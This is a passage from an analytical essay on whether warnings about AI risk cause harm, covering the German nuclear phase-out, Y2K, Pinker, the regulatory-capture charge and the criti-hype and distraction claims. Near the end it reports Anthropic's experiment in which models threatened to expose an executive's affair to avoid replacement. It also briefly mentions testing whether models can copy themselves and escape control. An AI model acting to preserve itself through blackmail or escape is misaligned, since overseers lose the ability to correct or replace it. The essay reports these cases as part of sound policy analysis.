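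Germany shows how fear can affect plants that have had no such accident. IPS Journal attributes the country's decision to close all its reactors after Fukushima in 2011 to widespread public opposition, which was decades old by then. An earlier government had passed a law to phase out nuclear power in 2002. Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives in 2010, then reversed itself a few months later, after Fukushima. The last three reactors closed in April 2023. France kept its reactors after Fukushima, so the accident alone cannot explain the German decision, and years of warnings probably explain part of it. Germany gave up a large source of low-carbon electricity and burned more coal than it would otherwise have needed to. A defender of the third premise should count this case as a loss, or at least as a precaution that did serious harm.

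Genetically modified food seems to be even stronger evidence against the premise. IPS Journal reports that the share of Americans who believed such food was safe had fallen to 37 per cent by 2014 and 27 per cent by 2020, although about 88 per cent of scientists in one survey considered it safe. If the scientists are right, the warnings could have prevented little harm, and the fear mostly destroyed benefits.

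Modified crops depend on the technique that scientists at Asilomar had openly warned about, yet according to IPS Journal the public still had high confidence in biotechnology in the early 1990s. The warning evidently did not ruin the field's reputation for the next fifteen years. IPS Journal argues that trust depends on whether people think a technology is safe, benefits society and is in responsible hands. If so, Asilomar may even have helped, since it gave the public some reason to think that scientists would restrain themselves. The cases are too few and too different to prove this, but they count against the claims that raising a danger always wrecks a technology and that it never does.

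### Why a prevented harm looks like a false alarm

The harms that Berg's group feared never occurred. Either the precautions worked or the experiments had been safe all along. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, later decided the alarm had been a mistake. People can doubt any successful warning in this way, because the disaster that would have shown it was right never happens.

The year 2000 computer problem is the best-known example. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so programmers feared that on 1 January 2000 computers would read the date as 1900 and fail. Some people predicted that planes would fall from the sky and nuclear plants would melt down. Organisations spent about a hundred billion dollars on repairs, according to the psychologist Steven Pinker, and almost nothing happened. He compares the programmers who took credit for this to a salesman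 who cites the absence of elephants as proof that his elephant repellent works.

A quiet night can be weak evidence that the bug was trivial, as the method from the earlier discussion of testimony shows. Suppose that before midnight someone thinks the bug is equally likely to be serious or trivial. If it is trivial, the probability of a quiet night is 0.99. If it is serious but programmers have repaired the important systems, the probability is still 0.9. A quiet night in a well-prepared country should therefore lower the probability that the bug was serious only from 0.5 to about 0.48. In an unprepared country, the probability of a quiet night with a serious bug is much lower, perhaps 0.1, so a quiet night there should lower the probability that the bug was serious to about 0.09.

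Pinker's strongest evidence is of this second kind. He points out that many countries and small businesses made no preparations and had no problems either. Defenders of the repairs can answer that these places depended less on computers, and that many used software which large suppliers had already corrected for all their customers. If that raises the chance of a quiet night, given a serious bug, from 0.1 to 0.6, the probability that the bug was serious falls only to about 0.38. There were also real failures. In Sheffield, a hospital program miscalculated the ages of pregnant women after the date changed, and more than 150 of them received wrong results from Down's syndrome screening. The predictions of general collapse were probably badly exaggerated, and a good part of the repair work was probably still necessary, though nobody can say how much of the hundred billion dollars was wasted.

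People can sometimes escape the paradox by measuring the danger before they remove it. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases from refrigerators and spray cans would damage the ozone layer. Scientists had measured severe ozone loss over Antarctica by 1985, and governments agreed to limit the gases in 1987. Few people now call the warning a false alarm, because the damage had already begun. The equivalent for AI would be experiments in which a system shows the dangerous behaviour on a small scale, so that researchers can test whether a remedy removes it.

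### Pinker's case against fear

Pinker objects to apocalyptic warnings rather than to all warnings, since he lists the ozone hole among the global problems that the world has dealt with. In *Enlightenment now*, Pinker (2018) writes, "False alarms to catastrophic risks can themselves be catastrophic." One of his examples is the nuclear arms race of the 1960s, which he blames on fear of a nonexistent Soviet lead in missiles. Another is the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which George W. Bush justified by the possibility that Saddam Hussein was developing nuclear weapons.

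These examples show a weakness in the third premise as stated. A false alarm can do much more harm than the loss of a technology's benefits. A government that believed a rival was about to build an uncontrollable machine might attack the rival's data centres or race to build one first, so $C$ should include the harm people do out of fear. The Iraq case also fits the earlier findings about testimony, since the public could not inspect the intelligence and had to trust the officials who described it.

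Pinker's second argument is that people have limited money, brainpower and anxiety, so spending them on exotic dangers leaves less for climate change and nuclear war. He also doubts the probabilities people give. Nobody can replay history and count how often AI destroys the world, so he regards a stated probability of 0.01 or 0.0001 as little more than a report of the speaker's confidence. This is a serious problem for anyone who multiplies a tiny probability by an enormous loss and declares the matter settled. It is less serious for someone who thinks the probability is 10 per cent, and it applies equally to someone who is confident that the risk is negligible.

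The argument he considers most important is that people who think humanity is doomed will see no reason to sacrifice anything to save it. He cites a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries. Most respondents who thought our way of life would probably end within a century agreed that, because the future looks grim, "we have to focus on looking after ourselves and those we love."

That finding doesn't show that expecting collapse caused the attitude, and most people would probably agree with looking after those they love in any case. Melanie Randle and Richard Eckersley, who conducted the survey, also reported that almost 80 per cent of all respondents agreed that people need to transform their way of life to create a better future, so many respondents must have endorsed both statements. By contrast, *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"*,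 a reply to Pinker, reports that fear about the future had been its author's greatest motive for activism. But one person's testimony is no better evidence about the public than the survey. A fair test would give some people a frightening message and others a frightening message with a remedy, then compare what they did.

Pinker denies the first premise in the case of AI. In Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, he argues that engineers develop AI like any other technology, testing it before they use it and adjusting it for safety. He thinks the disaster stories require people clever enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it. He quotes Russell's remark that civil engineers don't talk about "building bridges that don't fall down"; they just call it "building bridges."

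Russell responds that a safety culture protects people only because some people look for ways a system could fail and work out how to prevent those failures. This seems right, and it greatly weakens Pinker's appeal to that culture, because he can't rely on it to protect everyone while discouraging the warnings it depends on. He can still object to exaggerated warnings. But his confidence about AI in 2018 also rested on a factual mistake. He wrote that as far as he knew there were no projects to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do, when DeepMind and OpenAI had already made that their aim.

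### People who expect the work to fail

The defeatism charge is strongest against people who no longer believe in a technical solution. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that for years tried to work out how to make advanced AI safe, and Nate Soares is its president. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that the race to build superhuman AI has put humanity on the path to extinction. Kaste's *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh* reported that Soares and a colleague had given up on alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people intend. In *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (The Atlantic, 2025), Soares said that "we've run out of time" for adequate technological safeguards, and the article described people like him as tilting towards fatalism.

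So the description is accurate on the technical question, and such people can't use the second premise to ask for more alignment research. In their version of the premise, the work that can reduce the harm is political. Yudkowsky and Soares say it is not too late to change course, and they want everyone to stop building superhuman AI. Albergotti (2025) notes in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* that they also reject building it more slowly, and would close even a company founded to develop it safely. A complete fatalist would have no reason to write the book. Yudkowsky told Albergotti that someone "has to say what's actually happening and then see how the world responds", which expresses a modest hope.

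Albergotti doubts that a halt is possible, because humanity has never stopped innovating, even in the face of grave risks. This is also pessimism, though about politics rather than engineering. The historical claim is too sweeping, since biologists postponed a whole class of experiments in 1974. But they paused for less than a year and could already see ways to resume safely. Yudkowsky and Soares want a halt with no end date, in an industry worth far more money, so it is reasonable to be sceptical of their remedy.

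Their certainty also weakens their testimony. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) recalls that Yudkowsky once predicted that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". Someone whose earlier warning proved false is more likely to raise another false alarm, so a listener who relies on his word should give it less weight. The reviewer adds that a serial doom-monger can still be right, and anyone can check the book's arguments.

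Many others who warn are still trying to solve the problem. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 per cent, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). A person can hold that view and still work on a remedy, as doctors do with dangerous diseases. The two camps also disagree about publicity. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* describes one side as preferring moderate language because it keeps officials and academics listening, while MIRI's side thinks the public is tired of careful phrasing and might respond to a blunt case. Each side sincerely believes its own message and also thinks it is the more persuasive one.

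### What the warnings did to AI

Some safety research did follow the warnings of 2014 and 2015. The Future of Life Institute drew on Musk's donation to fund 37 research projects in 2015, and Russell founded a centre at Berkeley the next year to study how to keep AI under human control. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of *Human Compatible* describes the centre's main idea, which is that a machine should treat a command as evidence of what its owner wants rather than obey it literally. If the owner shouts and lunges for the off switch, the machine takes that as a sign that it has misunderstood, and lets itself be switched off. Russell admitted that there was no working example of a system that could start with the right range of guesses about what people might want, which is one of the hard parts.

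In 2017 researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind, several of them working on safety, published a method for training a system on people's judgements of which of two behaviours was better. Companies later used it to turn language models into helpful chatbots. This is good evidence for the second premise, because work on controlling AI produced a technique that made systems follow instructions more reliably. It is not evidence that the larger problem can be solved. Some of the research would surely have happened without any alarm, because developers need their products to do what customers ask, but the grants, at least, were directly connected to the warnings.

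The same technique also made AI more useful and profitable, which probably sped up its development. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a broader claim in a post on 3 February 2023, which Smoking Robot's *What The Hell Is This Photo Sam Altman Posted* (2023) reproduces. He wrote that in his opinion Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding when the subject was far from respectable, and played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI.

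Altman may have enjoyed telling a critic this, but he was in a good position to know why he and his colleagues founded OpenAI. However, he did not say that the warnings themselves had this effect. Hagey (2025), in *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, recounts that Yudkowsky at first advocated accelerating "the singularity", the point at which machine intelligence would transform the world. He influenced the investor Peter Thiel's early spending on AI and helped connect Thiel with DeepMind. So Yudkowsky's early enthusiasm and introductions may have caused some of the acceleration, with his later pessimism playing a smaller part.

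OpenAI is the clearer case, since its founders said from the start that they wanted AI to be safe and to benefit everyone. People who say that AI could transform or destroy the world also tell ambitious people that such AI is possible, and some of them will decide that they had better build it first. Critics such as Etzioni worried that warnings would deprive the world of AI's benefits. Altman's remark suggests that a warning can do a different kind of harm, which the premises leave out, by leading people to build the thing it warns about. If it leads people to build that thing faster than it leads people to make it safe, $p_1$ is larger than $p_0$, and the warning does harm even if it frightens nobody away from the technology.

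## 2023: the charge that warnings protect large AI companies from competition

In 2015 ITIF accused people who warned about AI of damaging the industry. By mid-2023 the heads of the leading AI companies were giving similar warnings and asking governments for regulation. Critics responded with nearly the opposite accusation, that the warnings would help the largest companies by keeping smaller ones out of the market.

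### The letter, the testimony and the statement

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4, then its best model, the week before. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not quickly agree to pause. They also wanted new regulatory authorities for AI, official tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, and liability for harm caused by AI.

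Elon Musk, Stuart Russell and several DeepMind researchers signed the letter, as did Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. The institute's list of prominent signatories does not include the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic. They had little commercial reason to sign, least of all OpenAI, because a pause would have given its competitors time to catch up. Musk had registered his own AI company that month, so a reader could suspect him of a commercial motive. But his motive would have been to catch up with the leading companies, and it is hard to attribute the same motive to the professors who make up much of the list.

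When Sam Altman testified before a Senate subcommittee on 16 May, he proposed licensing or registration for models above "a crucial threshold of capabilities" (Altman, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, 2023). According to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) of the hearing, he also recommended a new agency that could grant and revoke licences, safety tests that models would have to pass before release, and independent audits. One test would check whether a model could copy itself and escape from its developer's control. He thought "the frame of the letter is wrong" because he wanted standards rather than a pause of fixed length.

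Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall large companies ever coming to the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them". But Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Creator Wants an AI Regulatory Agency and That'll Totally Work* (2023) described Altman as following a common strategy among technology executives, who have learned to promote the kind of regulation they prefer rather than openly oppose regulation.

Two weeks later, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. It said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, like reducing the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. Altman signed this one, along with Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Microsoft's chief technology officer. The forum announcement *Statement on AI Extinction* remarked that nobody from Meta's leadership had signed.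 Many other signatories had no AI product to protect, including the climate campaigner Bill McKibben and the constitutional lawyer Laurence Tribe.

The statement proposed no rules, so it could not shut out competitors by itself. The critics complained that a frightened public would accept rules that shut competitors out.

### Stigler and Yandle

George Stigler's 1971 article "The Theory of Economic Regulation" is the usual source for the theory of regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the firms it regulates. Stigler wrote that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and that it operates primarily for the industry's benefit (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Quote of the Day*, 2018). Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article.

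Stigler analysed regulation much as economists analyse any other good. The state can prohibit, compel, tax and subsidise, and industries want it to use those powers on their behalf. One of the things they want most is control over the entry of new rivals. He pointed to the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new major airline to start since the board was created in 1938. Producers usually win such contests because they are few and well informed and have a lot at stake, while each consumer loses too little to organise. ProMarket (2021) traces this part of the theory to the economist Mancur Olson.

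Stigler wrote that industries acquire their regulation "as a rule", but he allowed that it may also be "thrust upon" them. Another contributor to ProMarket denies that industries generally acquire their regulation, and argues that it nearly always matters whether regulators believe a rule will have good consequences. If so, OpenAI's desire for a licensing agency would not show that the agency would do what OpenAI wanted.

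Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked in federal regulatory agencies, added the part of the theory that AI's critics use most. In "Bootleggers and Baptists", a 1983 article in the magazine *Regulation*, he asked why some rules attract support from people who have nothing else in common. His example was laws that close bars and liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists campaign for these laws on moral grounds, which gives politicians a respectable public reason to act. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, profit because their lawful competitors have to close for the day. The two groups don't need to conspire or even meet.

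In this model, the Baptists can be sincere and right about drink but still get a poor rule, as a well-known American case shows. In 1977 Congress in effect required new coal-fired power stations to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke, even if the stations burned low-sulphur coal from the western states. Environmental groups wanted cleaner air, and eastern mining interests wanted to stop power companies from switching to western coal. Sulphur pollution was harmful, but a plain limit on emissions would probably have reduced it more cheaply. The mining interests influenced the choice of remedy, but that isn't evidence about how harmful the pollution was.

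### What a fixed cost does to a small company

Rules that do some good can still favour large firms. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman. The Food and Drug Administration makes companies prove that new drugs are safe and effective, and large firms can afford that proof far more easily than small innovators can. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 was meant to make banks safer, but its administrative costs led many smaller banks to leave the business.

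Suppose a law makes every AI company, whatever its size, pay 5 million dollars a year for a safety audit. That is 0.05 per cent of revenue for a company earning 10 billion dollars, and 50 per cent for one earning 10 million. If each normally keeps a fifth of its revenue as profit, the audit barely reduces the large company's profit of 2 billion, but it turns the small company's profit of 2 million into a loss of 3 million. At that margin, a company needs revenue of at least 25 million to pay for the audit out of its profits.

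The large company might even gain from such a rule. If new competitors would have taken 1 per cent of its revenue, it would have lost 20 million dollars in profit. A rule that kept them out would leave it 15 million dollars better off after paying for the audit, even if the audits made nobody safer.

If the law exempts companies with revenue below $50 million, the small company pays nothing and gains a slight advantage over the large one. A company that grows from $49 million to $51 million would suddenly owe about a tenth of its revenue, but legislators could phase the cost in.

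The exemption helps much less if the law requires a licence, with an audit, for anyone who builds a large model. A small company can still sell services that run on other companies' models, but to compete with those companies by building its own large model, it has to pay for the audit and wait for permission before it has anything new to sell. The table shows the cost of the audit as a share of revenue under each version of the law.

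| Version of the law | Established company | Small company using others' models | Small company building a large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every company pays for an audit | 0.05% | 50% | 50% |
| Small companies are exempt | 0.05% | 0% | 0% |
| Any large model needs a licence and an audit | 0.05% | 0% | 50%, plus the wait for a licence |

The 50 per cent in the bottom row overstates the barrier. If training a large model costs 100 million dollars, a company earning 10 million needs investors to pay for it anyway, and the audit adds only 5 per cent to the bill. Delay could easily cost more than the audit. A start-up that spends 40 million a year on staff and computers loses 20 million if the agency takes six months to decide, and a refusal might put it out of business. So the audit fee probably matters less than who sits on the agency, how fast it works and whose standards it applies.

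Altman knew about this problem and told Senator Jon Ossoff that a new law should not stop small companies, researchers or open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. He suggested setting the threshold for regulation by the amount of computing power used in training or, preferably, by what a model can do, such as manipulating people or helping to create new biological agents. When Senator Peter Welch asked about the dangers of an agency, Altman named a burden that OpenAI could handle but a smaller company could not. But the licence he wanted would still have applied to any newcomer trying to build a model as good as OpenAI's.

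Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology at New York University who was testifying beside him, called regulatory capture "the other obvious peril". He feared rules that would only "keep out the little players". He still supported a new agency, and he had signed the pause letter, so he evidently thought he could worry about AI and also about who would profit from such concerns. Senator Josh Hawley was more sceptical. He said agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate", and proposed letting people harmed by AI sue the companies. Marcus replied that litigation can take a decade or more.

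One of Altman's answers was particularly useful to his critics. According to Hendrix, Senator Cory Booker asked whether it was dangerous for a few companies to dominate AI. Altman saw both benefits and dangers, and said one benefit was that the authorities would have fewer companies to watch at the frontier. This is a reasonable point about safety, since inspectors can supervise three laboratories more closely than three hundred, but a company seeking a monopoly would also want senators to believe it.

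### Andreessen's bootleggers

Marc Andreessen, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in technology start-ups, brought Yandle's model into the AI debate in June. *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’* (Shin, 2023) reports that he wrote the essay because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington.

*Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023) uses national Prohibition, rather than Sunday closing laws, as its example of Baptists and bootleggers supporting the same regulation. In Andreessen's account, the Baptists of AI are people who sincerely believe it is an existential risk: "strap them to a polygraph, they really mean it". The bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation created "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" protected from start-ups and open-source competition.

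The comparison is loose, because Yandle's bootleggers make money by breaking a law that their competitors obey, while Andreessen's would make money by obeying a law that their competitors cannot afford to obey. This puts Andreessen's closer to Stigler's airlines. They would also bear some of the cost. In the invented example, the large company gains 15 million dollars if the rule keeps rivals out, but it loses that gain if the licensing agency delays its next model long enough to cost it 15 million in profit. Established companies' support for a rule is therefore only a hint that it favours them, and finding out whether it does requires examining its text.

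Andreessen argued that the bootleggers win in practice. He cited the Dodd-Frank Act, which reformers wanted in order to deal with banks that were "too big to fail". Those banks grew much larger after it passed. Peltzman's account gives him some support. But the number of American banks had been falling since the 1980s, and several of the biggest grew by taking over failing rivals during the 2008 crisis, before the Act passed. A single example also isn't enough to show what usually happens.

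He accepted that bootleggers can use the Baptists as cover "even when the Baptists are right", and that attacking people's motives is not enough. On the risk itself, he argued that AI has no goals because it is not alive, and that people who predict catastrophe offer no testable hypothesis. The first argument is weak, since a chess program is not alive either and still plays to win. The second is better, at least against people who cannot say what evidence would change their minds.

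Later in the essay, Andreessen questioned the Baptists' motives after all. He suggested that some of them confess to building something terrible in order to claim credit for its importance, which is a version of the hype claim. Others, he wrote, are "paid to be doomers", and others belong to something like a cult. This gave up the distinction between sincere and self-interested advocates that made Yandle's model useful. If everyone who earns a salary by studying a danger counts as a bootlegger, hardly any expert can be a Baptist. Alan Jacobs, a literary scholar who annotated a copy of the essay, found that one of the links offered as evidence that universities pay people to attack AI led to a Stanford project that had examined AI's benefits as well as its dangers.

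### Ng and LeCun

On 30 October President Biden signed an executive order on AI, and on 1 November Britain opened an international summit on AI safety. That same week, two of the best-known AI researchers joined those accusing large companies of exploiting fear.

Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research team, told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies would rather not compete with open-source AI, so they were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". He thought lobbyists were using that fear to get laws that would badly damage open-source developers. In a post on X addressed to Max Tegmark, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry". He said Tegmark, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton were strengthening the lobbyists' case. LeCun expected that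 if the campaign succeeded, a few companies would control AI, which he regarded as a catastrophe in its own right.

LeCun's version is close to Yandle's, with the three executives as bootleggers and the three scientists as Baptists. Ng made the stronger claim that companies were creating the fear. This is hard to believe as an account of the fear's origin, since Wiener, Turing and Bostrom had all warned about superhuman machines before OpenAI existed. Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and LeCun, replied to Ng that he had left Google so he could speak freely about the threat. Ng could still be right that companies spread and exploited a fear they had not invented.

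Both men also had an argument that did not depend on anyone's motives. They signed a statement, published by Mozilla on 31 October, that called it "naive at best, dangerous at worst" to think that only tight proprietary control could protect society. Its signatories wanted outside researchers to be able to inspect models and find their faults, but they admitted that open models carry risks too. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer cannot recall it or stop them from removing its safeguards. A licensing agency that required developers to keep those powers would rule out open release, even by a company as rich as Meta, and an exemption for small firms would not help. That kind of safety rule would conflict with open development whatever Altman's motives were.

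Biden's order did much less than Ng and LeCun feared. Companies had to report their safety tests to the government if they trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, which was more than any publicly known model had used at the time. They did not need a licence. From 2024 on, the argument moved to American bills.

### OpenAI's lobbying in Europe

When Altman asked the Senate for regulation, OpenAI had already lobbied to weaken the European Union's AI Act, a broad law then under negotiation, Billy Perrigo reported in Time on 20 June 2023. The draft imposed strict duties on high-risk systems. In a paper sent to EU officials in September 2022, OpenAI had argued that GPT-3, an earlier model, was not high-risk by itself, although people could put it to high-risk uses. Google and Microsoft had also lobbied for lighter duties on the makers of general-purpose AI. The text that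 the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not treat general-purpose systems as high-risk in themselves, but it created separate, lighter duties for their makers. OpenAI said it had commented at the request of EU policymakers.

Altman had also said in London, eight days after the Senate hearing, that OpenAI would stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the Act. He withdrew the threat two days later.

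Defenders of the warnings can cite OpenAI's objection to the high-risk label against the simplest form of the capture charge, which is that the company wanted heavy regulation because small rivals could not bear it. A more careful accuser could reply that OpenAI wanted light rules for the products it was already selling and a licence requirement for later competitors. But OpenAI's position could also have been sincere. Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted licensing for the much more powerful systems he expected, and saw no need for it with the models of 2023, a view consistent with objecting to strict duties on GPT-3.

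A sincere company and a calculating one might both have lobbied this way, so the lobbying alone is weak evidence for either view. A company's response to a rule that placed real burdens on the largest developers and exempted newcomers would be better evidence, because a company that mainly wanted safety would have some reason to support the rule, while one that mainly wanted protection would have none.

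### The interests of the accusers

The people who made the capture charge also had money at stake. Andreessen Horowitz invested in AI start-ups, and in December 2023 it led a large investment in Mistral, a French developer of open models. Disconnect pointed out that the firm had been one of the biggest promoters of cryptocurrency before its co-founder announced that AI would save the world. Meta had released Llama 2 in July 2023 for most businesses to use free, and strict licensing rules could have ended that strategy. Ng ran a fund that builds AI start-ups, which benefit from cheap models.

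Like Altman's, these interests are a reason to trust the speakers less, but they don't refute the economic argument. Andreessen may also have stood to gain from the cartel he was attacking, because TechCrunch had reported in April that his firm was among the buyers of OpenAI shares.

Companies also did not divide neatly by size. Meta is a very large company, but its chief AI scientist was among the most vocal opponents of licensing. Christina Montgomery, who represented IBM at the Senate hearing, did not want a new agency and preferred to regulate particular uses of AI. Emad Mostaque ran Stability AI, a small developer of open models that had much to lose from licensing, yet he signed both the pause letter and the extinction statement. A company's business model predicts its position better than its size does, although Mostaque is an exception to that too.

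Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, warned that rules can "enable the big guys to get bigger". Hawley had gone further and doubted that any agency would stay honest. In September 2023 they nevertheless published a joint framework for AI legislation. It proposed licensing by an independent oversight body, with strict conflict-of-interest rules for its staff to make regulatory capture less likely. It also proposed a right to sue over harm from AI, as Hawley had wanted.

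## The charges that warnings sell products or distract from present harms

Using fear to shut out competitors helps a company only once a legislature passes the rule it wants, but critics have also described two ways a warning could help a company without any new law. The hype claim is that the warning advertises the company's products, and the distraction claim is that it draws attention away from harms AI does now. A sincere warning could still distract people, so the distraction claim doesn't have to accuse anyone of insincerity, though many people who make it do.

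### GPT-2 and criti-hype

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue almost any passage a user typed. OpenAI withheld the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. In what it called a staged release, OpenAI published a small version at once, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

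Some researchers accused OpenAI of courting publicity, and newspapers did write about an AI too dangerous to release. OpenAI also needed money. It set up a profit-making arm in March and took a billion dollars from Microsoft in July. But Microsoft could examine OpenAI's work for itself, so it had less need than newspaper readers to rely on the warning. The model does seem to have posed little danger. Nobody had found much misuse by November, and OpenAI's caution can't fully explain that, because two computer scientists from Brown University had published their own copy in August. This makes the forecast look wrong, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI was dishonest.

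Two years later, *You're Doing It Wrong* (Vinsel, 2021) coined "criti-hype", the word critics now use for this kind of publicity. Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, meant criticism that accepts a seller's exaggerated claims and turns them into nightmares. Yann LeCun recommended the essay in February 2023 and described criti-hype as work that magnifies a technology's imagined dangers, "feeding on and mirroring the hype" of its advocates. Vinsel also used the historian David C. Brock's phrase "wishful worries" for problems it would be nice to have. *AI Risks* (Schneier on Security, 2023) applied that phrase to fears about AI's far future.

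Vinsel's targets were mainly academics, journalists and film-makers, who could spread hype unintentionally and without being paid by a company. Some of them were critics of present harms. For example, someone who says that targeted advertisements can control how people vote is repeating what the sellers of advertisements want their customers to believe. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, a podcast episode with Vinsel, went further and described stories of ruinous technology as what people tell you "when they're selling something". This is an accusation against the seller, so it needs evidence that Vinsel's original idea did not.

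### Fear as marketing

In April 2026 David Sacks, an investor whom President Trump had made his adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a pattern of using fear to market its products. Anthropic had just withheld a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release. The model had found thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own, including old ones in the Linux kernel, and Anthropic gave about 40 companies early access so that they could repair their systems first. Sacks made the accusation on All-In (2026), the podcast he hosts with three other investors, in a 10 April discussion of the decision titled "serious or marketing stunt?" He cited GPT-2 and an experiment on blackmail, but conceded that the concern about cybersecurity was more legitimate.

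GPT-2 was OpenAI's model, and Anthropic did not exist until 2021, but the example is still relevant to the people involved because Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, helped write the GPT-2 paper. The blackmail experiment fits the hype claim less well, because a bank might well pay for a model that finds security flaws in its software but would have no use for one that blackmails its managers. In that 2025 experiment, Anthropic gave models access to the email of an invented company, which revealed that an executive who planned to replace them was having an affair. Anthropic's model often threatened to expose him, and so did several competitors' models.

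The hype claim is most plausible when the danger comes from something customers want. Mythos is a far better example of this than the blackmail, because a model that can break into software is both dangerous and worth buying. But an honest company and a cynical one would both mention that ability. Sacks also thought the Mythos warning had the most substance, which weakens his argument.

Fear can work as marketing only if people take danger as a sign of power. A researcher could test this by showing purchasing managers two announcements of the same model with the same test scores, adding a warning to one, and asking how capable the model seems and what they would pay for it. The answer probably depends on the product. People don't smoke cigarettes for the property that makes them deadly, and Nature's *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* pointed out in June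 2023 that tobacco and oil executives don't tend to talk about how lethal their products are.

For warnings to sell products, the apparent power of AI must attract buyers or investors who would otherwise have stayed away. Investment did rise along with the warnings. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, cite a report that funding for generative AI nearly octupled in 2023, to $25.2 billion. They find no evidence that the warnings caused this, and think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the money, which then caused more worry. One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, but their explanation is a good one regardless.

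The timing of events around Mythos is just as ambiguous. The Information's *Anthropic's Mythos Is a Security Powerhouse. It's Also a Budget Buster* appeared on 20 April alongside news that Amazon would invest up to 25 billion dollars more in Anthropic. But speakers on the podcast of 10 April had already discussed Anthropic's annualised revenue of 30 billion dollars, which they called the fastest growth ever. Anthropic had reached that figure before it could sell Mythos to the public. Better evidence would come from comparing similarly capable models announced with and without warnings, to see whether orders or valuations rose more after the warnings.

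Finally, the gain from a warning has to exceed what the company loses through regulation and public hostility. Suppose a warning raises a company's annual revenue of 30 billion dollars by 2 per cent, or 600 million. If the company withholds a model that would have earned 300 million a month, it loses that gain in two months, even before counting the effects of new rules or the customers it has frightened away. A company can avoid much of this loss by warning about AI in general and withholding nothing, but then it advertises its competitors' products as much as its own. The joint extinction statement of 2023 would therefore be an odd way for any one of the companies that signed it to market its products.

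### The distraction claim and its authors

The distraction claim became prominent as a reply to the pause letter. The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who did not welcome the citation. On 31 March, the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR, 2023), which Gebru founded, published their response.

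In their response to the letter, they argued that talk of "powerful digital minds" makes people trust chatbots too readily and shifts responsibility from the companies that build a system to the system itself. They also wrote that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms, including the exploitation of workers, data theft, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power. This claim was too strong, since the same response welcomed the letter's proposal for watermarks to distinguish real media from synthetic. But the letter did not address the workers, or the people whose writing and pictures companies had taken to train their models.

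The response also made claims about motives. It attributed the letter's concerns to longtermism, the view that improving the very long-run future is a leading moral priority, which it called a dangerous ideology. It described academics enjoying the AI boom as "largely financially beholden to Silicon Valley". Financial dependence might be a reason to distrust professors who praise AI, but it is an odd explanation for why professors would ask Silicon Valley to stop training its best models. Mitchell said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that the letter's narrative "benefits the supporters of FLI", the Future of Life Institute, to which Musk's foundation was a major donor.

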